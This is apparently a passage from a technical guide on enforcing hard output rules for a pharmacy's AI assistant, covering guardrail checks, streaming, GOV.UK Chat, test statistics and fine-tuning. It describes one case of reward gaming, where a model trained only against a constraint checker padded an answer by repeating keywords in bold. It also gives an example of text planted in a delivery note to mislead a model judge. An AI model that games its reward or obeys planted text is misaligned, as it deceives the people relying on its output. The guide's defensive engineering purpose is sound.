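The predictions in brackets assume independent attempts. Five attempts brought only about two-fifths of the predicted gain. Nearly all the answers were worded differently, but the models kept making the same mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier finding that different rules fail almost independently within one answer, because the correlation here is between repeated attempts at the same task.

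Self-correction helped most where the first answers were worst. Vasileva treats these figures as a rough guide because a few of the second calls failed. The models in the experiment also had to find their own mistakes, whereas the pharmacy's second call gives the model the exact error, such as "This draft has 332 characters". That may work better, but the experiment did not test it.

The decay factor in the table is the multiplier applied to the pass rate for each added rule, so higher is better. It was 0.922 in the earlier formula for all models. Averaged over the three models here, the pass rate with *k* rules was about 93.0% × 0.948<sup>*k* − 1</sup> without a plan and 90.2% × 0.952<sup>*k* − 1</sup> with one. Both formulas give about 64% for eight rules. Two of the models always wrote the plan and the third wrote it 56% of the time, so failure to write the plan can't explain the lack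 of improvement.

Retries can also let more violations through if the checker misses some. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a question to which half of the model's drafts contain personal data, and the checker catches 90% of those and raises no false alarms. If the software replaces each blocked draft with the fixed text, 50 violations reach customers. If it generates new drafts until one passes, about 91 do, because each new draft may contain a violation that the checker misses. The pharmacy therefore doesn't retry after an alarm for personal data. Retrying after a failed character count doesn't carry this risk, because the count doesn't miss long replies.

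### Fixed rules that override a judge

A model judge and a fixed rule can give different verdicts on the same text. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step processes, the fixed rule overrides the judge. In the guide's example, a user's post praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal. The judge classifies the post as safe because it is promotional but harmless. A rule in code then finds the email address and changes the verdict to "block".

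Code can override the judge only to block a text, not to release one, so a violation gets through only if both checkers miss it. If code catches 60% of violations and the judge 85%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.40 × 0.15 = 6%. However, the false alarms of both checkers add up.

Temporal recommends the pattern because a model judge can hallucinate and can be manipulated by text planted in its input. For instance, a customer might write in a delivery note that the pharmacy has approved all order numbers for release. If the reply quoted the note, the quoted text might mislead a model judge, but it couldn't affect a program that compares the order number with the customer's record.

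A judge may also lack necessary information. Databricks' product gives the judge only the text of the reply, without the system prompt, earlier conversation or tool results. Such a judge can't apply the pharmacy's exception for the customer's own order number.

In Temporal's example, the log keeps the judge's original reasoning next to the override, so someone can later see why they differ. The pharmacy, which accepts only a yes or no from its judge, records that answer and which rule was triggered.

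The developer also has to decide what happens when a check returns no result. Databricks' product allows up to 30 seconds for each check, in two attempts, and blocks the reply if it gets no readable result. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide to the filters for OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud, advises developers to check each response for an error showing that the filters did not run. Software that skips this step could deliver an unchecked reply. For a hard constraint, a missing result should count as a violation.

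### Checking text while the user reads it

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. Users can start reading sooner, but a check on the finished text comes too late to keep them from seeing a violation. The pharmacy sends each text message in one piece, so it can check the whole message first. Suppose it also opens a chat on its website, where an answer has 600 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens per second. Each check takes half a second, and the model keeps writing during the check. The developer could check the whole answer at the end or in chunks of 200 tokens.

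| Method | First text appears after | Answer complete after | Checks | Time a violation can stay visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then show it | 12.5 s | 12.5 s | 1 | None |
| Check each chunk, then show it | 4.5 s | 12.5 s | 3 | None |
| Show the text at once, check each chunk, withdraw violations | Almost at once | 12.0 s | 3 | Up to 4.5 s |

The last column covers only violations that the checker recognises in the text it receives. Checking in chunks can miss a name split between two chunks, with "Marlow" at the end of one and "Health" at the start of the next. Overlapping the chunks partly solves this. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the manual for the free toolkit NeMo Guardrails, describes chunks of 200 tokens that the software checks together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The second check then covers tokens 151 to 400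 and finds the full name, but by then the user has seen "Marlow". To prevent this, the software could hold back the last few words of each chunk until the next check. A 50-token overlap also can't help when the words that identify a number as personal data come 100 tokens before it.

Smaller chunks appear sooner but need more checks. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, the filter for AI agents on Amazon's cloud runs every 50 characters by default. No chunk size works for a rule about the whole answer. For example, the software can't detect that an answer is too long until the user has read most of it.

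AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of text until the filter has checked it. In asynchronous mode, users get the text immediately and the filter can only block later text. AWS warns that this mode can't mask personal data. Microsoft's filters also check text first by default, and for their asynchronous mode Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is more than three times the length of the pharmacy's longest text message, so a customer could read the whole reply before the warning came.

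NVIDIA's toolkit has the opposite default. When a developer turns on streaming with output checks, users receive each chunk before it is checked, and a violation only stops the rest of the answer. To enforce a hard constraint, the developer has to set `stream_first` to `False`. Databricks rejects all streaming requests when output checks are active.

Withdrawing text works only where the developer controls the screen. Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous mode to redact violations that users can already see, but the pharmacy can't take back a text message. Even on a website, the user may have read the text or taken a screenshot, as happened when ChatGPT deleted replies containing blocked names. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends checking text before showing it for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the pharmacy's web chat.

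### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, withholds answers after a failed check. It answers questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other services using the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service built it and began opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app in 2026.

The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record from October 2025, describes a chatbot that checks both questions and answers. Code first searches each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. A model also checks whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate answer.

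GOV.UK Chat shows users only the answers that pass a check against a numbered list of rules. A separate model call makes this check after the chatbot has written its answer. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules cover. The checking model returns `False | None` if the answer complies, or a result such as `True | "3, 4"` if it breaks rules 3 and 4. According to the terms of use in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the service "aims to withhold" an answer in which it detects personal data.

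The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains why the team chose this design. Testers who tried to provoke bad answers had found problems that the team did not expect to fix by changing the prompt. The team chose a single call for all the rules, despite the risk that such a complex prompt might fail. A separate call for each rule would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive, and fine-tuning a model would have required many training examples. The team also chose to show users one general message, without saying which rule the answer had broken.

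According to the decision record, false alarms are a particular concern because they would limit what the service could answer, while missed violations are acceptable for a closed pilot. Missed violations would be harder to justify in a public service with hard constraints.

The published results don't show how often the output check raises a false alarm or misses a violation. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. It reports that 90% of answers were accurate, that the service answered 88% of the questions within its scope, and that its guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts. The unanswered 12% may include some false alarms, but the report doesn't give a number. The jailbreak result is encouraging evidence about deliberate attacks, although the count can't include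 a successful attack that nobody noticed. It also doesn't show how often personal data gets past the check in ordinary use.

The official record lists precision and recall among the team's measures for parts of the system that classify text, but gives no values. The team has also published, without results, the software it uses to compare each part's output with the expected output (Government Digital Service, *govuk-chat-evaluation*). The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that no application of this kind is completely foolproof and that automatic monitoring flags possible problems for people to review.

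Checking the whole answer before showing it also makes users wait. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the Government Digital Service (GDS) simulated faster answers. Streaming did well in user tests, but GDS says it would have to redesign some of the guardrails first. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the service can't yet transfer them.

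### The pharmacy's decisions

The pharmacy runs its code checks first and treats a missing result as a violation. It reruns all the checks on every rewritten or newly generated reply and every completed template. If a reply breaks several rules, the personal-data rule takes priority, so a draft that is too long and contains a home address never goes to a second call for shortening.

| What the software finds | Response | Reason |
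|---|---|---|
| More than 300 characters | A second call shortens the draft, using its measured length. If that fails, the software sends a template or the fixed text. | Code can check the new version exactly. |
| The name "Marlow Health" | A second call replaces the name with "another pharmacy" or removes the sentence. If that fails, the software sends the fixed text. | A new reply to the same question would probably name the rival again. |
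| Personal data, found by code | The software withholds the reply and sends a template such as "We will deliver to the address on your account", or the fixed text. A judge can't overrule the code. | Redaction can leave the person identifiable, and retries give violations more chances to get through. |
| Personal data, flagged only by a span model or judge | The software withholds the reply and sends a template or the fixed text. A person later reads a selection of the alarms. | Most alarms are false, but customers can't wait for a review. |
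| A reply cut off by the token cap | The software generates one new reply, then sends the fixed text if that also fails. | The missing ending may contain something important. |
| A check that fails or takes too long | The software sends the fixed text. | Nobody knows whether the reply complies. |
| A second fixed text in the same conversation | Branch staff contact the customer. | The assistant is unlikely to answer the question. |

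## Testing adherence before and after release

The pharmacy's developer now has a check for each rule and a response to each failure, but doesn't yet know how well they work together. Testing should measure two rates. The draft rate is the share of the model's drafts that break a rule, and it determines how often the pharmacy pays for a second call or sends a fixed text. The delivered rate is the share of messages that still break a rule when they reach the customer. This rate should be zero, and a test can show how high it might be.

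### Testing the checker first

A checker that misses violations makes every later result look better than it is, so the developer first runs it on outputs that people have already labelled as compliant or not. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how well models keep to constraints in long conversations, compared four candidate judges on answers that two language models had generated as examples of compliance or violation.

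Real violations are rare, so the developer has to construct most examples of them, for instance by adding a phone number to a compliant reply. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built 820 writing tasks, each with an output. Of these outputs, 391 complied and 429 broke at least one constraint. Each instruction combined constraints that code can check, such as a word count, with a constraint on topic or tone.

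Their own checker uses a language model to split the instruction into separate constraints. The model writes a short program for each constraint that code can check, and judges topic and tone itself. A logic solver then combines the results. The table compares this checker with four others, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It treats violations as the positive case, whereas the paper calculates precision and recall for compliant outputs.

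| Checker | Violations missed (of 429) | Recall | False alarms (of 391) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, shown two examples | 347 | 19% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 90% | 173 | 44% |
| Several judge roles that debate | 117 | 73% | 60 | 15% |
| One judge call per constraint, plus solver | 81 | 81% | 49 | 13% |
| Programs and judge calls, plus solver | 23 | 95% | 18 | 5% |

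The plain judge passed four out of five violations, partly because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. The optimised prompt mostly replaced misses with false alarms, and only the programs reduced both. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may judge better, but a program would still count more reliably.

In all 23 remaining misses, GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the program, and the altered version complied. The pharmacy can prevent this by having its software pass the text directly. The method also failed with a small model, GPT-4o mini, which misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions and wrote keyword searches to check topics. With only three rules, the developer can decide personally which ones code should check.

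Some studies report only how often a judge agrees with people. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) gives an agreement of 0.82 for its judge of semantic and legal constraints. Agreement alone is not enough for a hard constraint, because if 99% of replies comply, a judge that passes every reply agrees with people 99% of the time but catches no violations. The developer needs to measure recall and the false alarm rate separately, with enough labelled replies to make both estimates reliable. If a checker catches 190 of 200 labelled violations, its measured recall is 95%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

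The labelled examples should resemble the replies that the checker will assess in use. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with more constraints and in dialogues of four or more turns, so a judge that passes a test on single messages still needs testing on long conversations.

### Building the test set

The pharmacy needs five kinds of request:

- **Ordinary requests**, such as "Is my order ready?", drawn at random from what customers actually write.
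- **Requests where the forbidden content is the natural answer**, such as "Which other pharmacies are open on Sunday?", "What is the pharmacist's direct number?" or "Tell me everything about ibuprofen".
- **Long conversations** in which the customer keeps asking for more detail.
- **Requests in other languages**, where span models recognise names less well. A reply in Russian should end up as the fixed text, because the software blocks letters outside GSM-7.
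- **Requests whose correct answers look like violations**, such as the address of the Marlow Road branch or directions that mention Marlow Health Centre. Without these, a system that blocked every reply would get a perfect score.

Results for ordinary and difficult requests must stay separate, because only ordinary requests that resemble real messages can show how often violations happen in normal use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user messages. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts' similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real messages. Testers can still find faults with such prompts, but finding no violations does not establish an upper limit on the violation rate in ordinary use. For realistic tests before release, the pharmacy can use old messages to its branches,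 with the personal data replaced by invented data.

The test set also needs several wordings of each difficult request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval, a test of 541 prompts, with nine variants of each prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change the task or a value in the constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The paper's measure, reliable@10, counts a case as passed only if the model complies with the original prompt and all nine variants.

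GPT-5 complied with 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the groups of ten, which required it to comply with every prompt in the group. If it had a 95.9% chance on each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass 0.959<sup>10</sup>, or about 66%, of the groups. If its success depended only on the original case, it would pass 95.9%. The result lies between the two, so some cases are harder than others, but the variant matters too. In groups of four, made up of the original and three variants of one kind, GPT-5 passed 90.4% with rewordings and 86.5% with an extra instruction. A developer who adds a harmless sentence to a prompt therefore has a reason to retest the other rules.

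### Running and scoring

The developer runs each difficult prompt several times, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If a prompt leads to a violation one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten runs have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

The test must use the same settings as the live system, including the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so a less probable one, such as a rival's name at 20%, would never appear in the test but would appear regularly in live use.

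Scoring should be strict. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 25 types of instruction that a program can check and scores every response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks the original and the seven versions made by removing formatting asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and the response passes if any of the eight complies.

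Loose scoring exists because strict scoring can reject a response that follows the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks make an exact search fail. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.89% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.30% under loose scoring.

Loose scoring is unsafe for hard constraints. Zhou and colleagues point out that a response that breaks a word limit can pass once the program has deleted its first line. A reply that names Marlow Health only in its last line would also pass. Customers receive the whole message, so the pharmacy counts only the strict score. Comparing the two scores can still reveal an easy repair. If many drafts are too long only because they begin with "Sure, here is your reply:", the software can delete that line before it checks and sends the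 message.

Programs check each reply against the length and name rules. For personal data, the test software first searches each reply for every value in the invented customer records, and then people or a tested judge model look for any personal data the search missed. The developer should record the share of replies that pass every rule, as well as the result for each rule.

### What a clean result proves

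Suppose a test finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for a small *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean independent replies | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows per million replies |
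|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A test of 3,000 replies with no violations supports the claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%, but no stronger claim. Smaller tests can be misleading. Kaur calculates that a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% would complete a 520-prompt test without a violation 59.4% of the time.

One violation in 3,000 replies raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. The developer must set the number of replies in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually get a good result by luck. After repairing a fault, the developer should test with new prompts, since success on the old ones may show only that the repair works for those prompts.

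The bound covers only violations the checker can detect. If the checker catches only half of all violations, 3,000 replies without an alarm support a violation rate below 0.2%. Kaur therefore recommends using positive controls, cases known to contain a violation, to measure how often the checker catches them.

### Why repeated samples count for less

The pharmacy could also get 3,000 replies by running 300 prompts ten times each, but these would not be independent trials, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one question in 300 is of a kind that always leads to a violation. A random sample of 300 questions has a (299/300)<sup>300</sup>, or about 37%, chance of including none of that kind, and repeating the same questions doesn't change this.

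Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike those replies are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 replies are worth about 1,580. With *ρ* = 1, they are worth only 300.

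A test with no violations gives no information about *ρ*, so the cautious approach is to count prompts instead of replies. By that count, 300 prompts without a violation support "below 1%", however many times the developer ran each one. Translations and rewordings of the same request also form groups. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, 1.88 times as large for mathematics questions translated into several languages, and 3.05 times as large for a test with many questions about each text.

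For measuring a rate, new prompts are therefore a better use of money than repeat runs of the same prompts. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, while asking twice as many questions once each cuts it by half for the same cost.

A report should give the number of prompts, the number of responses, and whether it counts failures by prompt or by response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response that users would experience.

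### Correcting for the checker's errors

When a checker scores a large test, the share of replies that it flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate, so

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

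Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Suppose the pharmacy's personal data checker flags 150 of 10,000 drafts, or 1.5%, and has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The true rate is then

(0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.94 ≈ 0.53%.

About 53 drafts contain personal data. The checker flags 150 drafts, of which 50 contain personal data and 100 are false alarms. If the software withholds every flagged draft, about 3 violations in 10,000 replies still reach customers.

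The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. At 98.5% the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99.5% it would be about 1.1%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty of the labelled set in the standard error:

√( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)<sup>2</sup>*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *t*<sup>2</sup>*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> ) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* replies, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the specificity measured on *m*<sub>0</sub> compliant examples, and *r* the recall measured on *m*<sub>1</sub> violating ones. With 1,000 compliant and 200 violating examples, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.2%. With 10,000 compliant examples, it narrows to 0.2% to 0.9%. Labelling more violating examples would hardly change the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide which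 kind to label more of.

The correction becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also shows that a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the text. Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model, judged whether answers to biology questions were correct. Its recall and specificity added up to 1.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using error rates measured on one model to correct the results of another can make the worse model look better. When the pharmacy changes its model, it therefore has to label a new sample of replies before it corrects any figures.

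### Forecasting violations that a test is too small to show

A million customers will ask questions that no test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how risky the worst of these questions will be. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted output, even if it never did so in the test. They convert *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and take the ten highest scores. For many kinds of data, such extreme scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extend the line to forecast the highest scores for a larger number of prompts.

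In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a *p* of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%, so −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75 again, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a *p* of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Forecasts this imprecise can't prove that a rule holds, but the pharmacy could use one as a warning that violations will appear in wider use even though the test found none.

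The method assumes that later questions come from the same mix as the test questions. It also needs very small probabilities, which ten runs per prompt can't measure. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from token probabilities, which may not be available to developers who use a hosted model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare probabilities by devoting more samples to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a violation. This approach uses the model's internal values, so it is practical only for models that developers run themselves.

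### China's testing standard

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets minimum sizes and pass marks for this kind of testing. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at AI services that could influence public opinion. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the figures.

| Material | Minimum size | Sample tested | Pass mark |
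|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None set | None set |
| Questions that may draw out unsafe content | 2,000, updated monthly | 1,000 scored by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | 300 | At most 5% refused |

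The 90% mark is in the main requirements, while the other figures come from an appendix "for reference". The 31 risks range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to infringing rights over personal information. Like the pharmacy's lookalike cases, the questions that the model should answer are there to expose a service that refuses too much. Providers also need a procedure for reassessing the model after important updates.

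The standard tests general content safety and would be far too lenient for a hard constraint, because a service could produce 100 unsafe outputs in 1,000 and still pass. The standard might also barely test individual rules. The list of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about rights over personal information, and a random half of the list would contain about ten of them. Ten answers without a violation would show only that the violation rate on such questions is below about 26%. CSET adds that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete to release new models.

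### The pharmacy's test plan

The pharmacy tests its blocks before it tests the model. The developer replaces the model's draft with a planted text, lets the rest of the system run as usual, and reads the message that arrives on a test phone. This tests both whether the checker flags the text and whether the software then withholds it.

| Planted draft | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A compliant reply of exactly 300 characters | Delivered |
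| The same reply with one more letter | Shortened by a second call |
| The 300-character reply plus an emoji | Delivered without the emoji |
| "MARLOW-HEALTH opens on Sundays." | Rewritten without the name |
| "We are next to Marlow Health Centre." | Delivered |
| "Order PH-204913 is ready." (the customer's own) | Delivered |
| "Order PH-204931 is ready." (someone else's) | Template or fixed text |
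| "Call Priya Shah on 01632 960147." | Template or fixed text |
| "Call the branch on 01632 960100." | Delivered |
| A 340-character reply with the customer's home address | Template or fixed text, with no second call |
| A compliant reply while the span model is switched off | Fixed text |
| A short reply with the stop reason `max_tokens` | One new reply generated |

The developer also plants faulty rewrites, such as a shortened reply that now names Marlow Health, to confirm that the software checks second drafts. Every planted text must give the expected result.

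The test of the whole system then uses 10,000 replies.

| Requests | Number | Runs each | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages, chosen at random | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Requests where a violation is the natural answer | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Conversations of six turns with an insistent customer | 100 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Requests in other languages | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Requests whose correct answers look like violations | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

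The test software stores each draft and the delivered message, so the developer can calculate both rates. A second programmer writes the scoring code for length and names from the specification, because a copy of the live checker would repeat its bugs. People check for personal data by reading all 3,000 delivered replies to the ordinary messages, which takes about 17 hours at 20 seconds per reply.

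The pharmacy releases the assistant only if no delivered message in any group breaks a rule and the system blocks at most 2% of the compliant lookalike replies. If a violation gets through, the developer fixes the fault, adds the violating text to the planted drafts and repeats the test with new ordinary messages. If the readers miss nothing, finding no violations in those messages supports the claim that the rate of personal-data violations in similar traffic is below 0.1%. The length rule needs no such estimate because the software checks the length of every message.

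### Monitoring and retesting after release

Customers will soon write things that the test set didn't include. Suppose the pharmacy sends 100,000 messages a month. The second programmer's code searches all of them for length and name violations each night. People check a random sample of 1,000 delivered messages a month for personal data. If they find no violations in one month, that supports a claim that fewer than 0.3% of messages break the personal-data rule. Three such months together support a claim of fewer than 0.1%, as long as the system and its traffic haven't changed.

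A random sample contains few messages from risky conversations, in which the customer mentions a rival, asks about another person or keeps asking for more. If 2% of messages come from such conversations, the sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. The readers therefore also check 200 messages from risky conversations. The pharmacy reports these separately because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

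The readers also review some of the alarms to see whether the share of false ones is changing. A sudden fall in alarms may mean that the model has improved or that a checker has stopped working. To check which has happened, the software sends a few planted drafts addressed to a test phone through the live system every day. The samples contain customers' data, so the pharmacy limits who can read them and deletes them after the review.

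The developer investigates every confirmed violation, even if the estimated violation rate is still low. They search the stored messages for similar cases, fix the cause and add the violation to the planted drafts.

The developer repeats the full test after every change to the model, the prompt, a checker or the data that the assistant can read. Where possible, the pharmacy requests a fixed version of the model, so that the provider can't replace it unnoticed. To compare two versions, the developer gives both the same prompts and compares the results prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends. This removes much of the noise caused by some prompts being harder than others. It also reveals new faults that can't be seen in the totals. For example, the new version might break a rule on 9 of the 200 tempting prompts, down from 12 with the old version, even though the old version handled 7 of those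 9 correctly.

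## Training the rule into the model or checking each output

If too many drafts break a rule in testing, the pharmacy can fine-tune the model to break it less often or rely on the checks alone. It can also combine fine-tuning with checks, because fine-tuning changes the drafts and a check only determines what happens to them afterwards.

### How training puts a rule into a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts, writes a compliant answer to each, and trains the model to give those answers a higher probability. For "Which other pharmacies are open on Sunday?", the example might be "I only have the opening hours of our own branches, which are closed on Sundays." This gives the model something to write instead of a rival's name. The examples contain no violations, so training makes violations less likely only indirectly.

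Example answers can still have a large effect. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from initial training on general text combined with training on example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which warns that it may not hold for other models.

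Preference training adds a bad answer to each prompt, such as "Marlow Health opens on Sundays." A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce

−ln σ( β · [ ln(*p*<sub>good</sub> / *o*<sub>good</sub>) − ln(*p*<sub>bad</sub> / *o*<sub>bad</sub>) ] ),

where *p* is the probability of an answer under the model in training, *o* is its probability under the original model, and σ is the logistic function. The fixed number β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the result is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the result falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1. The bad answer becomes less likely, but its probability never reaches zero.

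Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers if a program can assign rewards to the model's own answers. One method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Suppose the model writes 16 replies, and the 12 that follow the rule get a reward of 1 while the 4 that break it get 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each compliant reply scores about 0.58 and each violation about −1.73. Training then makes replies with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

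If all 16 replies comply, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each reply has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, about 28% of 16-reply groups contain at least one violation. At 0.2%, only about 3% do. Training on ordinary requests therefore becomes less effective as violations become rarer, and the developer needs prompts that are likely to elicit violations.

### IFBench and unfamiliar rules

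A model can get better at the rules it is trained on without getting better at others. IFEval, the test described in the previous section, has only 25 types of instruction, and developers often train on the same types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types, all of which a program can check. One requires twice as many statements as questions in the text. The test's 300 prompts combine these constraints with requests that real users had sent to a chatbot.

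GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, whereas some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Some of the gap must have another cause, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Their training experiments give better evidence of overfitting, since adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training data improved results on IFEval but made much less difference on IFBench.

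They then used GRPO to train several open models on IFEval's 25 types and 29 others that appear in neither test. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had already gone through preference training.

| Kind of instruction | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6% | 89.3% |
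| All | IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Counting | IFBench | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| Sentences | IFBench | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Training clearly helped with unfamiliar constraints, but the model still failed more than half of them. It also failed about one in ten length instructions, a type it had been trained on.

The training data affected how far the gains carried over. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither test puts more than three in a prompt. In one experiment, sentence limits ranged from 20 to 40 in training but from 1 to 20 in the test, and the model did worse than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. A developer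 training for the pharmacy's limit should therefore use many limits around 300 characters instead of 300 alone.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. Starting from the preference-trained model, GRPO scored 89.65% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67%. On IFBench they scored 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. GRPO's advantage is therefore well established only for familiar constraints.

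DPO was at a disadvantage because the model learned little from its training data about the hardest combinations of constraints. The researchers paired good and bad answers from five existing models, which mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% had only one constraint to meet and 2% had five.

### What the training costs in answer quality

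If a program checks only the constraint, a useless answer that complies gets full reward. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model responded by repeating the keywords in bold.

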